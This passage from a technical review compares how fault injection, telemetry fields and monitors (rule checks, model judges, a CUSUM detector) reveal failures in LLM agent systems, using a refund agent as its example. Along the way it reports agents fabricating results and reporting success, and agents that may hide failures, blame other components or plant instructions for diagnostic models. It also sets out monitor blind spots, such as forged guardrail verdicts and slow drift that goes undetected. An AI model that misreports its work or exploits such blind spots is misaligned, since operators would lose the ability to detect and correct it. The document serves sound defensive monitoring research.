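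The engineer must also confirm that the fault took place. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faulty runs but excluded 318 that ended before the point of injection. Such runs are easy to mistake for recoveries. In Iannillo's tests, agents gave the right answer in 15 of 45 runs in which a tool had stopped responding, but in all 15 the agent had never called the tool.

llmmas-otel writes the record in step 5 on the affected span itself, in attributes that give the fault's type, the rule that triggered it and, for a delay, its length. An engineer must strip these before she tests a monitor, because real faults carry no such labels. MCP-Injector instead writes a separate log entry, which an engineer can match with the trace after the monitor has given its verdict.

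An engineer who uses llmmas-otel can move the attributes to such a log, but she should also check the content for signs of the injection. ChaosLLM simulates an unreachable tool by raising its own error, and in five runs one of the models copied the raw error text into its answer. If the real tool would have worded the error differently, a monitor could learn to recognise the injector.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tried llmmas-otel on a small demonstration with two agents and on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. They gave each system 30 programming tasks, ran each task five times per condition, and injected a one-second delay into either the first model call or a message. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay. In the demonstration, this ratio averaged 1.05 for the model call and 1.30 for the message. In ChatDev, it averaged 48.1 and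 59.2, with medians of 13.9 and 6.6.

They interpret this as a small delay that cascades through the later steps, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. A one-second pause does not change the text the model receives, and it is hard to see how else it could add 48 seconds to a run. If ChatDev's running time varies by a minute between runs, as it easily could in a system with many model calls, the same calculation would give large ratios even without a fault. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show whether chance alone produces ratios this large.

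### Faults that agents notice and faults that they accept

Agents usually recover from faults that produce an error message. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) wrapped agents' tools in a fault injector and ran 1,280 tests in which the agents booked meetings and flights, handled support tickets and processed orders. In the runs with faults, 15 to 20 per cent of tool calls went wrong. Agents with a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of the 47 errors they encountered, and agents that also reviewed their own failures recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that the simpler design is more robust, but the samples are too small to establish that.

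The same caution applies to Gupta's finding that rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, did the most damage. Agents completed 93.75 per cent of tasks under rate limits and 98.75 per cent under timeouts. With 80 runs for each fault, that is a difference of four runs. The recovery figures also count only explicit errors, so they leave out faults where the injector returned partial data.

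Tool results that are wrong but plausible are much more dangerous than obviously broken ones. Iannillo's ChaosLLM injects faults by intercepting tool calls. He tested it on five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, with three OpenAI models and 45 runs for each kind of fault. Slow tools made no difference, since the agents waited. When a tool stopped responding, 28 of the 45 runs reached the 60-second limit. When he scrambled the result completely, the agents still answered correctly in 37 runs, mostly by ignoring the tool. But when he changed a number slightly or altered a single character, they answered correctly in only 20 runs. His table of outcomes shows a confident wrong answer in 24 of the other 25 runs, although his text gives 26.

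*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) isolates the effect of a single bad tool result more carefully. It records every tool response in a normal run, then repeats the run with the recorded responses, changing exactly one. This makes any new behaviour much easier to trace to the fault. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, AgentCheck sends it to the real tool. The recording run also uses real tools, so recording the refund agent on the live payment service would pay out a real €43.20. Mazumder and Lia therefore recommend using read-only or isolated servers.

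Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. On average, the agents passed 92 per cent of the scenarios with timeouts, server errors, denied permissions or renamed fields, but only 47.5 per cent of the data-quality scenarios, in which tools returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. In one scenario, a user asked for the current population of India and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis, but it agrees with Iannillo's finding.

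AgentCheck can also repeat the same fault after the developer has tried a repair. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, while the score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 with every repair the researchers tried. Retries also raised the score on denied permissions from 3 to 10, but only because the activation condition limits the fault to one response, so the second attempt succeeds. A real denied permission would normally affect every call, and retries would not help. For some faults, this agent's scores without any repair differed by two or three scenarios out of ten between two sets of runs, so a small improvement is weak evidence that a repair worked.

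When AgentChaos injected faults into model calls, agents often detected server errors and timeouts and tried again, but truncated replies looked like valid output and passed from one step to the next. Truncation caused the largest fall in pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt.

Zhou and colleagues have the most data on faults injected into messages between agents. They ran 100 tasks, including shopping, office work and software repairs, with three models and three ways of connecting the agents. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2 per cent ended in a failed task. The researchers call a failure silent if the agents neither rejected the message nor stopped. They had complete detection records for 8,335 of the failures, about two-thirds, and 20.7 per cent of those were silent.

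| Injected fault | Silent share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Final evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

A lost message usually halts the work, but a message missing three fields can still pass for a complete one. The reported failure rate can include runs with correct answers, because some tasks also required the expected supporting evidence. In the researchers' own example of a silent failure, the final answer was correct.

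Several studies conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its model. In AgentChaos, faults lowered MapCoder's pass@1 on a set of programming problems by 46 to 49 percentage points with all four models tested. MapCoder passes its work down a fixed pipeline. The other three systems compared lost 15 to 25 points. Their ranking varied by model, although AgentChaos claims that it is identical for every model. EvoMAC, which improves its solution over several rounds, lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other three models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a rigid pipeline is fragile. Jia and colleagues similarly found that designs with loops neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that caused linear ones to collapse.

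Zhou and colleagues found an even larger difference. Agents with a second route for their evidence completed 53.0 per cent of tasks despite the faults, compared with just over 3 per cent in the two designs without one. This is partly because the second route branched off before the interceptor that injected the faults, so it carried an undamaged copy of the evidence. When the researchers made the fault reach every route, the advantage disappeared.

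### Surviving a fault and revealing it

These experiments mostly show whether an agent survives a fault, but an operator choosing signals needs to know whether the monitoring would reveal it. An agent can survive a fault that the monitoring misses. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents with a second route completed every task under fault, but in 97.2 per cent of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. An operator monitoring only the success rate would not have noticed the problem until the second route failed too.

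| Tool or study | Where the fault enters | What the results say about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | tool call | nothing; they measure success and recovery |
| ChaosLLM | tool call | nothing directly; they measure outcomes, including wrong answers without an error |
| AgentCheck | one tool response | nothing; they measure whether the agent handled the fault and warned the user |
| MAS-FIRE | prompt, response or message | little; they concern how well systems tolerate faults |
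| AgentChaos | model call | how well software can name the fault from the agent's output |
| *When Messages Go Wrong* | message | whether the agents themselves rejected the message or stopped |
| llmmas-otel | model call, tool call or message | nothing yet; the tool produces traces for engineers to compare |

ReliabilityBench, ChaosLLM and AgentCheck test whether an agent survives injected faults, not whether its operator is alerted to them. AgentCheck also scores whether the agent recognised that something was wrong, but an agent that warns its user has not necessarily alerted the operator. An agent may even invent a result after a tool fails and report success.

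AgentChaos comes closer to a test of monitoring. Its rule-based diagnosis named the right kind of fault about 52 per cent of the time, and a language model did so about 47 per cent. For truncation, the most harmful fault, accuracy was 4.3 per cent, and according to AgentChaos, developers tend to blame the model's ability instead. This diagnosis uses the agent's output, but the provider's response usually includes a reason for stopping, which OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend recording. A monitor that checked this reason might recognise some truncated replies at once, but it would miss others, such as a reply cut short by a broken connection.

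An llmmas-otel experiment provides aligned traces from faulty and fault-free runs, which is nearly everything needed to test a monitor properly. The remaining steps are to remove the labels, give the traces to the monitor, and count the faults it detects and the false alarms it raises on fault-free runs.

### What is missing from the fault lists

Injectors are good at imitating operational faults. Services time out, return errors, cut off responses and serve old data, and an engineer can reproduce each of these repeatedly at a chosen moment. But an injected timeout can miss the side effects of a real one. ReliabilityBench imitates a timeout by returning an error without calling the tool, and the timing operators in MCP-Injector act before a call goes through or instead of it. A real payment service may pay a refund before its reply is lost, so a retry would pay the customer twice. If the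 injector skips the first payment, the test would record the retry as a successful recovery.

The result also depends on how long a fault lasts. Iannillo's faults persist for the whole run, although he notes that most production incidents are brief. AgentCheck's faults each affect a single response, and it injects only one at a time. Results from AgentChaos suggest that combining faults matters, because its compound settings lowered MapCoder's pass@1 by up to 86.36 percentage points.

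Other failures occur when no component is broken. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, a guide for developers, warns that teams most often forget disruptions to the business process, such as a late approval or a rejection by another department's system. Every service responds and the monitoring looks healthy, but the work fails. For the refund agent, this could happen if a new rule sends damaged kettles back to the manufacturer and nobody adds it to the agent's instructions. An engineer can test this by changing the rule, but injecting a delay or error at a boundary would not reproduce it.

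The refund that overlooks the discount is even harder to reproduce with an injected fault, because every component and every instruction is correct. AgentChaos can change the amount in the model's tool request from €43.20 to €48.00 before it reaches the refund tool. But the injection would have caused that error, not the model. If the model had written out its calculation, the trace would show a correct sum of €43.20 followed by a request for €48.00. A monitor could easily detect that contradiction, but a model that had really forgotten the discount would have written €48.00 in both places.

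## What a trace must contain to show a fault and its origin

In August 2026, *When Agentic Executions Fail*, by Chenkai Zhang and colleagues, used the AgentChaosBench benchmark to test language models as monitors on matched faulty and fault-free traces. The models almost always recognised broken tools but rarely recognised most other faults. TelemetrySuffBench, a benchmark from the same month, removes fields from traces group by group to find out which ones a reader needs. The results depend heavily on whether the reader must detect that a run went wrong or identify where it went wrong.

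### Naming the fault from one trace

Zhang and colleagues used five applications, including one that turns questions into database queries and one that researches and writes a book. In each, three to five agents pass work to one another and call tools. The researchers ran every application on five inputs under eleven conditions, ten with an injected fault and one without. This produced 275 traces, 250 of them faulty. Each faulty trace has a clean counterpart on the same input. All the agents used one locally hosted model at temperature zero, to keep other differences small.

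Each model judge received a single trace and ranked the conditions that might explain it. Guessing among eleven conditions would be right about 9 per cent of the time. Four judges from the Qwen family ranked the right fault first in 13.6 to 19.2 per cent of the faulty traces, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 24.8 per cent. Localisation was also poor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right component first in 31 per cent of cases and got both the component and the fault right in 22 per cent.

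Results varied widely between faults. The table shows how often the right fault was among a judge's first three guesses, out of 25 traces for each fault.

| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| Another agent responds late | 13 | 7 |
| Tool responds late | 9 | 11 |
| Same tool call repeats | 6 | 2 |
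| Task goes to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| Tool output is corrupted | 5 | 4 |
| Oversized response fills the context | 1 | 0 |
| Guardrail is bypassed | 1 | 1 |

With three guesses, a random ranking would include the right answer about 28 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better on the first two faults, which leave an explicit error in the trace. On the other eight combined, it found 38 of 200, or 19 per cent, which is worse than random.

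This is partly because judges often concluded that nothing was wrong, their usual verdict on a bypassed guardrail. Such verdicts lower the score on faulty runs but raise it on healthy ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised 22 of the 25 clean traces as clean, and Qwen3-14B recognised 24. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of three false alarms in 25, a shop handling 10,000 refunds would get more than a thousand false alarms, although 25 traces are too few to estimate the rate well.

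### Faults that show only against a reference

An error status means much the same in every run, so a reader can recognise a failed tool from one trace. Many other faults are reference-dependent, meaning that a reader has to compare the trace with a reference, such as a clean run, to recognise them. For example, Zhang and colleagues count a response as oversized if it is more than 1.3 times its size in the clean run. A judge with a single trace may see an output of 12,000 characters, but it cannot tell whether that is oversized without knowing the output's size in the clean run.

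To test how much a reference helps, Zhang and colleagues gave some of the judges both the faulty run and a clean run on the same input. Qwen3-14B then included the oversized response among its first three guesses 55 percentage points more often, and the slow tool 35 points more often. Its score over all faults rose by 10.7 points, while the two smallest judges gained less than five points.

An operator will rarely have such a close match. When a customer asks for a refund on order 4417, the operator has no second run of the same conversation that is known to be healthy. The operator can instead use a range of normal sizes and durations from many earlier refunds, but a response 30 per cent larger than usual could easily fall within that range.

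Even the benchmark's clean runs were imperfect controls. Zhang and colleagues added about 15 seconds to some requests between agents, but the affected spans ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than their counterparts in the clean runs, because the time the other agent spent on its own work varied enough to obscure the delay.

The clean run did not help detect the bypassed guardrail, and recall stayed the same or fell by up to five points. To create this fault, the injector overwrites the guardrail's verdict with a pass. According to Zhang and colleagues, the clean run also contains a pass because the input is benign, so the two records look alike. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the fault, which requires the guardrail to pass a request that violates a policy. If a request was harmless, the forged verdict did not change the outcome, and a judge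 that called the run healthy was arguably right. The low score is therefore weaker evidence about dangerous requests than it first appears.

A forged approval can still be hard to detect. Suppose the refund shop has a guardrail that checks who owns an order, and something forges its approval of order 4471. The trace shows "pass", as it would for any legitimate refund, so comparing it with a clean run of another refund would not reveal the forgery. To detect it, a monitor needs the customer's account (88), the account on the order (93) and the rule that they must match. It can then repeat the check and compare the result with the recorded verdict.

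Similarly, adding the clean run lowered recall on corrupted tool output by 5 to 15 points, because plausible wrong text has no consistent feature that marks it as corrupted. Two healthy outputs may also differ, so the judge has to identify which differences matter.

### Whether the telemetry or the reader failed

Telemetry may contain evidence of a fault even when the fault is missed. Zhang and colleagues ran an automated audit that compared every faulty trace with its clean counterpart and looked for the expected signal, such as three calls to one tool with identical input. They report an unambiguous signal in the released traces for all faults except delays between agents, which normal variation often masked.

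The repeated tool call is the clearest example of a fault that the trace showed but the reader missed. The judges read a compact version of each trace with one line per span, and that line included the number of identical calls. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the right fault among its first three guesses in only 2 of 25 cases. A rule that flagged three identical tool calls would have found all 25, since the audit had checked for that pattern. Zhang and colleagues left a rule-based detector to future work, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The rule would need some care, because in one run with a different injected fault, the agent framework made 1,591 identical polls of an event queue.

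The model judge was also unstable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek-V4-Pro test at temperature zero, 48 per cent of the judge's first choices changed, although overall accuracy moved by less than a point. Steady average accuracy therefore does not mean that an operator can rely on a single diagnosis.

A second caution is that every benchmark fault that was invisible at first was made visible before the test. When an injected fault left no signal, Zhang and colleagues found the problem in the injector and repaired it. They argue that dropping such cases would have biased the set towards easy faults, but repairing them has a similar effect. Some were presumably failed injections, which had to be fixed. But in production, a real fault that takes effect without leaving a trace is not altered to make it easier to find. The audit therefore shows that the benchmark is usable, but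 provides little evidence of what share of production faults an operator's telemetry would reveal.

A detector can also find an injected fault by recognizing a mark left by the injection. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) edited real agent traces to imitate a stale read, in which an agent uses an old version of a file. The edit changed a link in the trace so that a step depended on an earlier event instead of the latest one. A simple baseline that looked only for the mark of this edit found every altered step, so the researchers did not count scores on these faults as evidence about failure detection. They also tried changing a value and rebuilding the links, but could not establish that this method was free of such shortcuts.

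Zhang and colleagues report no comparable baseline. Their artificial tool delay, for example, always lasts about 15 seconds, so a detector trained on the benchmark could learn that number and miss a real delay of six seconds. A detector that an engineer tuned to the data would have this problem, but Zhang and colleagues' own judges do not, because they received no training on the traces.

### Rules for patterns already known

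AgentTelemetry, a software package built on OpenTelemetry, appears to do much better than the model judges. *AgentTelemetry* (Balusu, 2025) reports a detection rate of 1.0 across eight fault types: circular delegation between agents, endless tool retries, runaway cost, an overfull context, breaches of a token budget, unusual latency, answers without support in retrieved documents, and tool calls that nobody can link to a decision. The package includes analysis code for patterns of this kind, so Balusu knew in advance what to look for.

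This result is compatible with AgentChaosBench's. Both fault sets include repeated calls, excess context and latency, but Balusu's has no forged guardrail verdict, misrouted task or corrupted tool result. The tasks also differ, since a rule for endless retries has to recognise one pattern, while Zhang and colleagues' judges had to choose among eleven conditions. Balusu's description gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every run would also have a detection rate of 1.0.

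The comparison does support using simple rules for faults with a definite pattern. There is little reason to use a language model to count retries. Most of the patterns on Balusu's list need only names, times, counts and costs, which the package records by default. But the check for unsupported answers compares the words in an answer with those in the retrieved text, so it would need the content that the default setting leaves out.

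Balusu later expanded the study. According to Zhao and colleagues, the published version covers 14 fault types, five ways of recording telemetry and 2,940 configurations. It compares which faults each way of recording can expose, which is closer to an operator's choice of signals than comparing judges would be.

### A wrong choice that takes effect later

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) studies a fault that looks more like an agent's own mistake. In its simulated workflows, an agent must update one record and check the result. At an early step, the injector replaces the correct reference to that record with one that is valid but wrong for the task. This has no effect until several steps later, when the program looks up the reference, finds the other record and updates it without raising an error. A final verifier compares the record that changed with the one that should have changed,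 and reports a failure.

Suppose a customer of the refund shop has bought a kettle and, more recently, a toaster. She complains about the kettle, but an early step stores "latest order" as the order to refund. Both orders exist, and a reference to either one works. Three steps later, the program looks up "latest order", and the refund tool refunds the toaster. The tool did what the agent requested, but the agent had chosen the wrong order three steps earlier.

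The July 2026 draft standard *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) distinguishes the root cause, the events that propagate it, the event that exposes it and the terminal event at which the task fails. Here, the choice of "latest order" is the root cause, the lookup and refund propagate it, and the final check exposes it. The draft forbids diagnostic software from choosing the exposing or terminal event as the root cause merely because it is closest to the failure.

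Zhu and Pu generated 312 traces, 96 clean and 216 faulty. They injected each fault at one of nine components, including planning, memory and a model call, and the injector recorded the true origin. They then asked five language models whether each run contained a fault and which step introduced it. Each model saw the same traces in several versions, called views, with different fields removed.

The detection score is F1, calculated here as 2PR / (P + R) from precision P and detection rate R. Origin accuracy is the share of faulty traces in which the model named the exact step. Each range runs from the worst of the five models to the best.

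| View of the trace | Detection F1 | Origin accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata (names, types, statuses, tool arguments, links) | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Fields with a generic place in OpenTelemetry or OpenInference | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Full structure with content redacted | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Identifiers, types, order, statuses and links only | 82.7–100% | 0% |

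OpenInference is a set of tracing conventions for AI applications that builds on OpenTelemetry. Zhu and Pu represented both with the same conservative set of fields, so the third row is one result, not two independent ones. OpenTelemetry may still capture the missing evidence of an origin if an operator switches on its opt-in fields, which can hold model outputs and tool results.

Full traces were enough for most of the models to identify the right step in most cases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each did so in 97.2 per cent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 90.3 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7 per cent, but Qwen 3.7 Max did so in only 33.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the strongest judge in AgentChaosBench, so stronger models might well improve on the scores there.

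With the metadata view, the models named the downstream symptom in 97.9 per cent of answers. In the refund example, such an answer would identify the visibly wrong toaster payment as the fault and miss the earlier choice that caused it.

The near-perfect detection scores are largely due to the final verifier. Every faulty run ended with a failed check, and most views included its status, so a model could detect the fault by reading the last line. The full trace also contained the expected and actual targets, which effectively gave the model the reference. The trace of the €48.00 refund has no such line unless the shop builds a check that recomputes the amount.

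Even a monitor that flagged every trace as faulty would have an F1 of 82 per cent, because 216 of the 312 traces were faulty. The worst model given redacted content scored below that, and the worst model given only structure scored barely above it.

### Which fields identify the origin

To find out which information mattered, Zhu and Pu divided the fields into seven groups, which they call factors, and removed them one at a time. They used 216 of the traces, 144 of them faulty. With nothing removed, origin accuracy ranged from 40.3 to 100 per cent across the five models.

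| Factor removed | What it contains | Origin accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision content | the reference that a step chose | 0% |
| Provenance | which record each reference pointed to, and retrieved source documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Verifier evidence | expected and actual target | 39.6–99.3% |
| Terminal status | event statuses and exceptions | 41.0–100% |
| Propagation relations | links between steps and handoffs | 56.2–100% |
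| Tool and state data | inputs, general outputs, tool results, memory operations | 81.2–100% |

The seventh factor is identity, which covers agent names and roles, event types and tool names. Zhu and Pu measured its contribution most clearly in a smaller set of fields, which contained identity, decision content, provenance and verifier evidence. The models located 86.1 to 100 per cent of origins with all four, but 5.6 to 61.8 per cent without identity.

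Four of the five models did as well or better when tool and state data were missing. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra downstream detail can draw a model towards a later event. Recording every intermediate state may therefore make diagnosis slightly worse, at least if a language model reads the whole trace at once.

The zero for decision content follows from how Zhu and Pu built the faulty traces, which come in 108 pairs. Within each pair, the same wrong reference enters at different steps, but all later events and the final failure match. The reference chosen at each step is the only recorded difference. If the software replaces those choices with the same placeholder, the two traces become identical, and so do the instructions and lists of possible answers that accompany them. Zhu and Pu confirmed this by comparing the complete inputs for every pair.

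Let x be the common input, and let a and b be the two true origins. Suppose a reader names a with probability p(a | x) and b with probability p(b | x). It can name only one origin at a time, so

p(a | x) + p(b | x) ≤ 1.

Its average accuracy over the pair is half that sum, so it is at most 50 per cent. A better model or a longer prompt cannot raise this limit, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

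The proof shows that the origin was unknowable. The models scored zero rather than nearer 50 per cent because 98.1 per cent of their answers named the step that looked up the reference. That step was the first visible sign of trouble, but it was never the origin.

The result is also partly built into the experiment, because the generator put the whole difference between two origins into one group of fields and then removed that group. In a real agent, evidence of a decision can appear in more than one place. The decision to refund €48.00 appears in both the model's reply and the arguments of the tool call, so an operator could lose one record and keep the other. The proof supports the narrower rule that an operator must keep at least one field that differs between the origins she wants to tell apart.

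A smaller test with a different fault gave the same result. In 25 faulty traces, one of several components accepted evidence that it should have reconciled first. GPT-5.6 Sol located 92 per cent of the origins in the full traces. Without decision content it located none, though it still correctly classified 96.7 per cent of runs as faulty or clean. The first result is therefore less likely to be specific to delayed references, although Zhu and Pu again built the matching traces themselves.

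### The same task on natural failures

Locating the origin is much harder when nobody planted the fault. Zhu and Pu gave the same five models 218 failed runs from TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures. The models identified the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of cases and the right component in 16.1 to 41.7 per cent. With all content redacted, both scores were zero.

Some of that difficulty comes from the number of possible answers. *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25.1 candidate steps per run in 175 of these traces, and as many as 59 in one. Random guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time, or somewhat more often because some runs are short. The full-trace results are better than chance but far from useful for automatic diagnosis. The score of zero with redacted content is below chance, so the models must have declined to answer or consistently chosen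 the wrong sort of step.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant from three agent systems. They ran 380 tasks, kept the 220 that failed, and asked experts to mark the responsible component and the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If an agent invents a fact but a later verifier should have caught it, they blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until then.

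Pei's draft treats the same verifier as a possible contributing factor. In Zhu and Pu's synthetic traces, the origin is where the injector acted. A diagnosis can therefore be wrong under one definition and right under another. The experts also disagreed at times. Their first-round agreement on the step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They resolved uncertain cases in discussion, but some of a model's "errors" may be defensible readings of the run.

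Chen and colleagues also removed information in stages, which reveals more about natural failures than redacting everything at once. Their best method for reading a recorded trace was to let a model search it and retrieve fields as needed.

| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata about the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
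| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The reported 76 per cent improvement from the first row to the last is a rise from 17 to 30 per cent in how often the right step was identified. Even so, inputs clearly matter. A log of outputs alone cannot show whether "refund €48.00" is a sensible answer to an incomplete order record or a mistake about a complete one.

The reader in this experiment also knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy with the complete trace averaged 26.1 per cent instead of 30.3. Knowing the right outcome is often enough to detect a failure, such as a refund of the wrong amount, but here it helped only modestly in finding the step that caused the failure. Letting the reader rerun the system from a suspicious step raised accuracy to 33.3 per cent. Rerunning the refund agent this way would require a copy of the payment service that does not move real money.

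Newer models did not do better in Zhu and Pu's test, but the text they were given may have lacked some of the causes. Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of long requests, leaving 3,000 characters of each, whereas Chen and colleagues' reader could search the complete trace.

### When the right answer is that the origin is unknown

The pairs of identical inputs also allow a direct test of whether models admit that evidence is missing. Zhu and Pu told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" if a trace did not point to one origin. They then gave the models pairs of traces that had different origins but the same visible content, so any specific answer was unsupported, even if it happened to be correct.

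None of the models named an origin when the traces contained very few fields, but several became overconfident when the traces contained as much information as possible without distinguishing the two origins.

| Model | Unsupported answers, plain instruction | After an instruction to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
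| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter instruction helped three models, but it also led GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to decline more of the cases in which the evidence was sufficient. The share they declined rose from 24.3 to 34.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0 to 0.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In a new set of generated traces, the instruction reduced unsupported answers for four of the five models, so its exact effect is uncertain.

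A long, detailed trace can mislead an operator if it lacks the field that shows where a fault began. A diagnosis based on it may cite many real events and still be a guess. Before using a model judge to assign blame, the operator could test it on pairs of traces from her own agent. She would inject the same fault at a different step in each run, remove the fields that distinguish the two traces, and see whether the judge still named one step as the origin.

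### Choosing the fields

Different tasks need different records, and a field that is useless for one may be essential for another.

| Task | What to record | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a tool failed | status and error type | none |
| Notice a delay, loop or oversized result | duration, output size, tool name and whether arguments repeat | normal range, or a limit on repeats |
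| Notice a wrong amount or forged approval | tool arguments and results, plus the guardrail's input and verdict | the rule in force |
| Find the step where a wrong choice began | each choice, the agent and step that made it, the information it received and the record it referred to | the intended result |

For the toaster refund, the last row means recording that the planning step chose "latest order", that this reference pointed to the toaster at that moment, and that the customer had asked about the kettle. "Latest order" will point to something else once she places another order, so an engineer who looks it up a week later could reconstruct the events incorrectly.

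Pei's draft requires less than this. Every event must have identifiers, a time, a sequence number, an actor, a phase, a type and a status. The draft recommends, but does not require, references to inputs and outputs, tool and model versions, duration and token use. A system could therefore record every required field and still have too little evidence to find a wrong choice. The draft is an individual proposal that expires in January 2027. It reports no experiments and does not claim working exchange between systems.

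The draft tells operators to label any explanation from the model as self-reported, and it does not require the model's hidden reasoning. If the refund agent requests €48.00 and writes "refunded at the price paid", the request is an observed fact, but the explanation is only a claim. Pei also warns that an agent or tool may try to hide a failure, blame another component or insert instructions into text that a diagnostic model will read.

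A trace can record decision content without copying every prompt. In Zhu and Pu's synthetic traces, this content was a short reference and a label for its type. The refund shop could record an order number, an amount, the discount applied and the version of the refund rule, without the customer's full message. This would be enough to check many refunds. But Chen and colleagues found that agents' inputs helped considerably with natural failures, so short fields chosen in advance will miss some causes. For example, an agent may choose the wrong order because the customer's sentence was ambiguous.

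The main cost of full content is reading it. The raw traces in AgentChaosBench had a median of about 108,000 tokens, and the largest had about 638,000. At roughly four characters per token, 10,000 traces of median size would take up only a little over 4 GB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read all 275 raw traces for $16.45 and the compact versions for $1.91. At the same rates, reading 10,000 traces would cost about $600 for raw traces or $70 for compact ones.

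Reading the raw traces cost more than reading the compact ones but did not improve the diagnosis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the right fault first in 21.6 per cent of the raw traces and 24.8 per cent of the compact ones. An operator can reasonably screen runs with a compact view and use the complete record for the few that need investigation. This result does not justify deleting the complete record, because the compact view includes only a short preview of each output and may cut off the decision that explains a failure.

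Privacy is the stronger reason to record less. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a product that receives OpenTelemetry traces, notes that the opt-in setting for capturing prompts and responses is in the agent's own instrumentation. A monitoring product that receives the traces cannot supply text the agent never sent, so the team responsible for the agent has to decide before a failure occurs whether to capture it.

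Like OpenTelemetry, Pei recommends storing large or sensitive content separately and putting a reference in the trace. Pei's reference also carries a sensitivity label and a hash, which is a short code computed from the content. An investigator with permission can retrieve the original and use the hash to check that nobody has changed it. The hash does not make the content anonymous, though. There are fewer than 10,000 possible refunds below €100, so anyone who knows the hashing method could hash every amount and find that €43.20 produces the hash in the trace.

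Recording the right fields doesn't help if the software discards the trace. Software that decides at the start of a run whether to record it will miss many failures by chance. Pei therefore recommends deciding later and keeping runs that end in failure, break a fixed check or are flagged as abnormal by a monitor. This works for the payment timeout, but the €48.00 refund ends successfully and, without a check on the amount, meets none of those conditions. The software could already have deleted the refund's trace by the time a monthly comparison with the order totals revealed the missing €4.80.

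## Statistical monitors, fixed checks and model judges compared

A fixed check on the amount would have flagged the €48.00 refund while its trace still existed. An operator could also use a model judge, or a statistical monitor that learns what healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them. Dubey (2026) tests all three in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, though not always on the same runs.

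The work is a single-author preprint. Most of its agents ran on small local models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It draws on 2,823 runs. According to the introduction, 770 of these involved live agents with real tools, but according to a later section, all of them did.

### A monitor that adds up small surprises

Dubey's basic monitor turns each step of a run into 43 numbers. Thirty-two form an embedding, a numerical summary of the step's text computed from three-character sequences without a language model. Four describe token uncertainty, meaning how improbable the model's own choice of words was. The other seven describe the action's type, duration, output length and any error.

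The monitor trains only on healthy runs. A small network learns to predict the numbers for the next step from the steps so far, and the prediction error measures how surprising the step is. Let z_t be this surprise at step t, scaled so that 0 is typical of healthy runs and 1 is one standard deviation above typical. Healthy runs contain odd steps too, so an alarm on single steps needs a high threshold and will miss smaller changes that persist. The monitor therefore keeps a running sum, a method known as CUSUM:

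S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ).

Each step subtracts the allowance κ from the sum, which never falls below zero. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 3, and a fault raises the surprise to 1 at every step. The sum grows by 0.5 a step, reaching 3.0 at step six and triggering the alarm at step seven, when it exceeds the threshold. One step alone would need a surprise above 3.5 to trigger the alarm. After an isolated odd step, the sum gradually falls back to zero.

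The formula also implies that the monitor will miss a fault that raises the surprise to only 0.4, because the sum stays at zero however long the run lasts. Dubey found that no monitor of this kind detected slow drift away from the goal, probably because each step was predictable from the one before. A short run can also end before the sum is high enough to raise an alarm. The refund agent makes three model calls and two tool calls, so a surprise of 1 at each would bring the sum to only 2.5.

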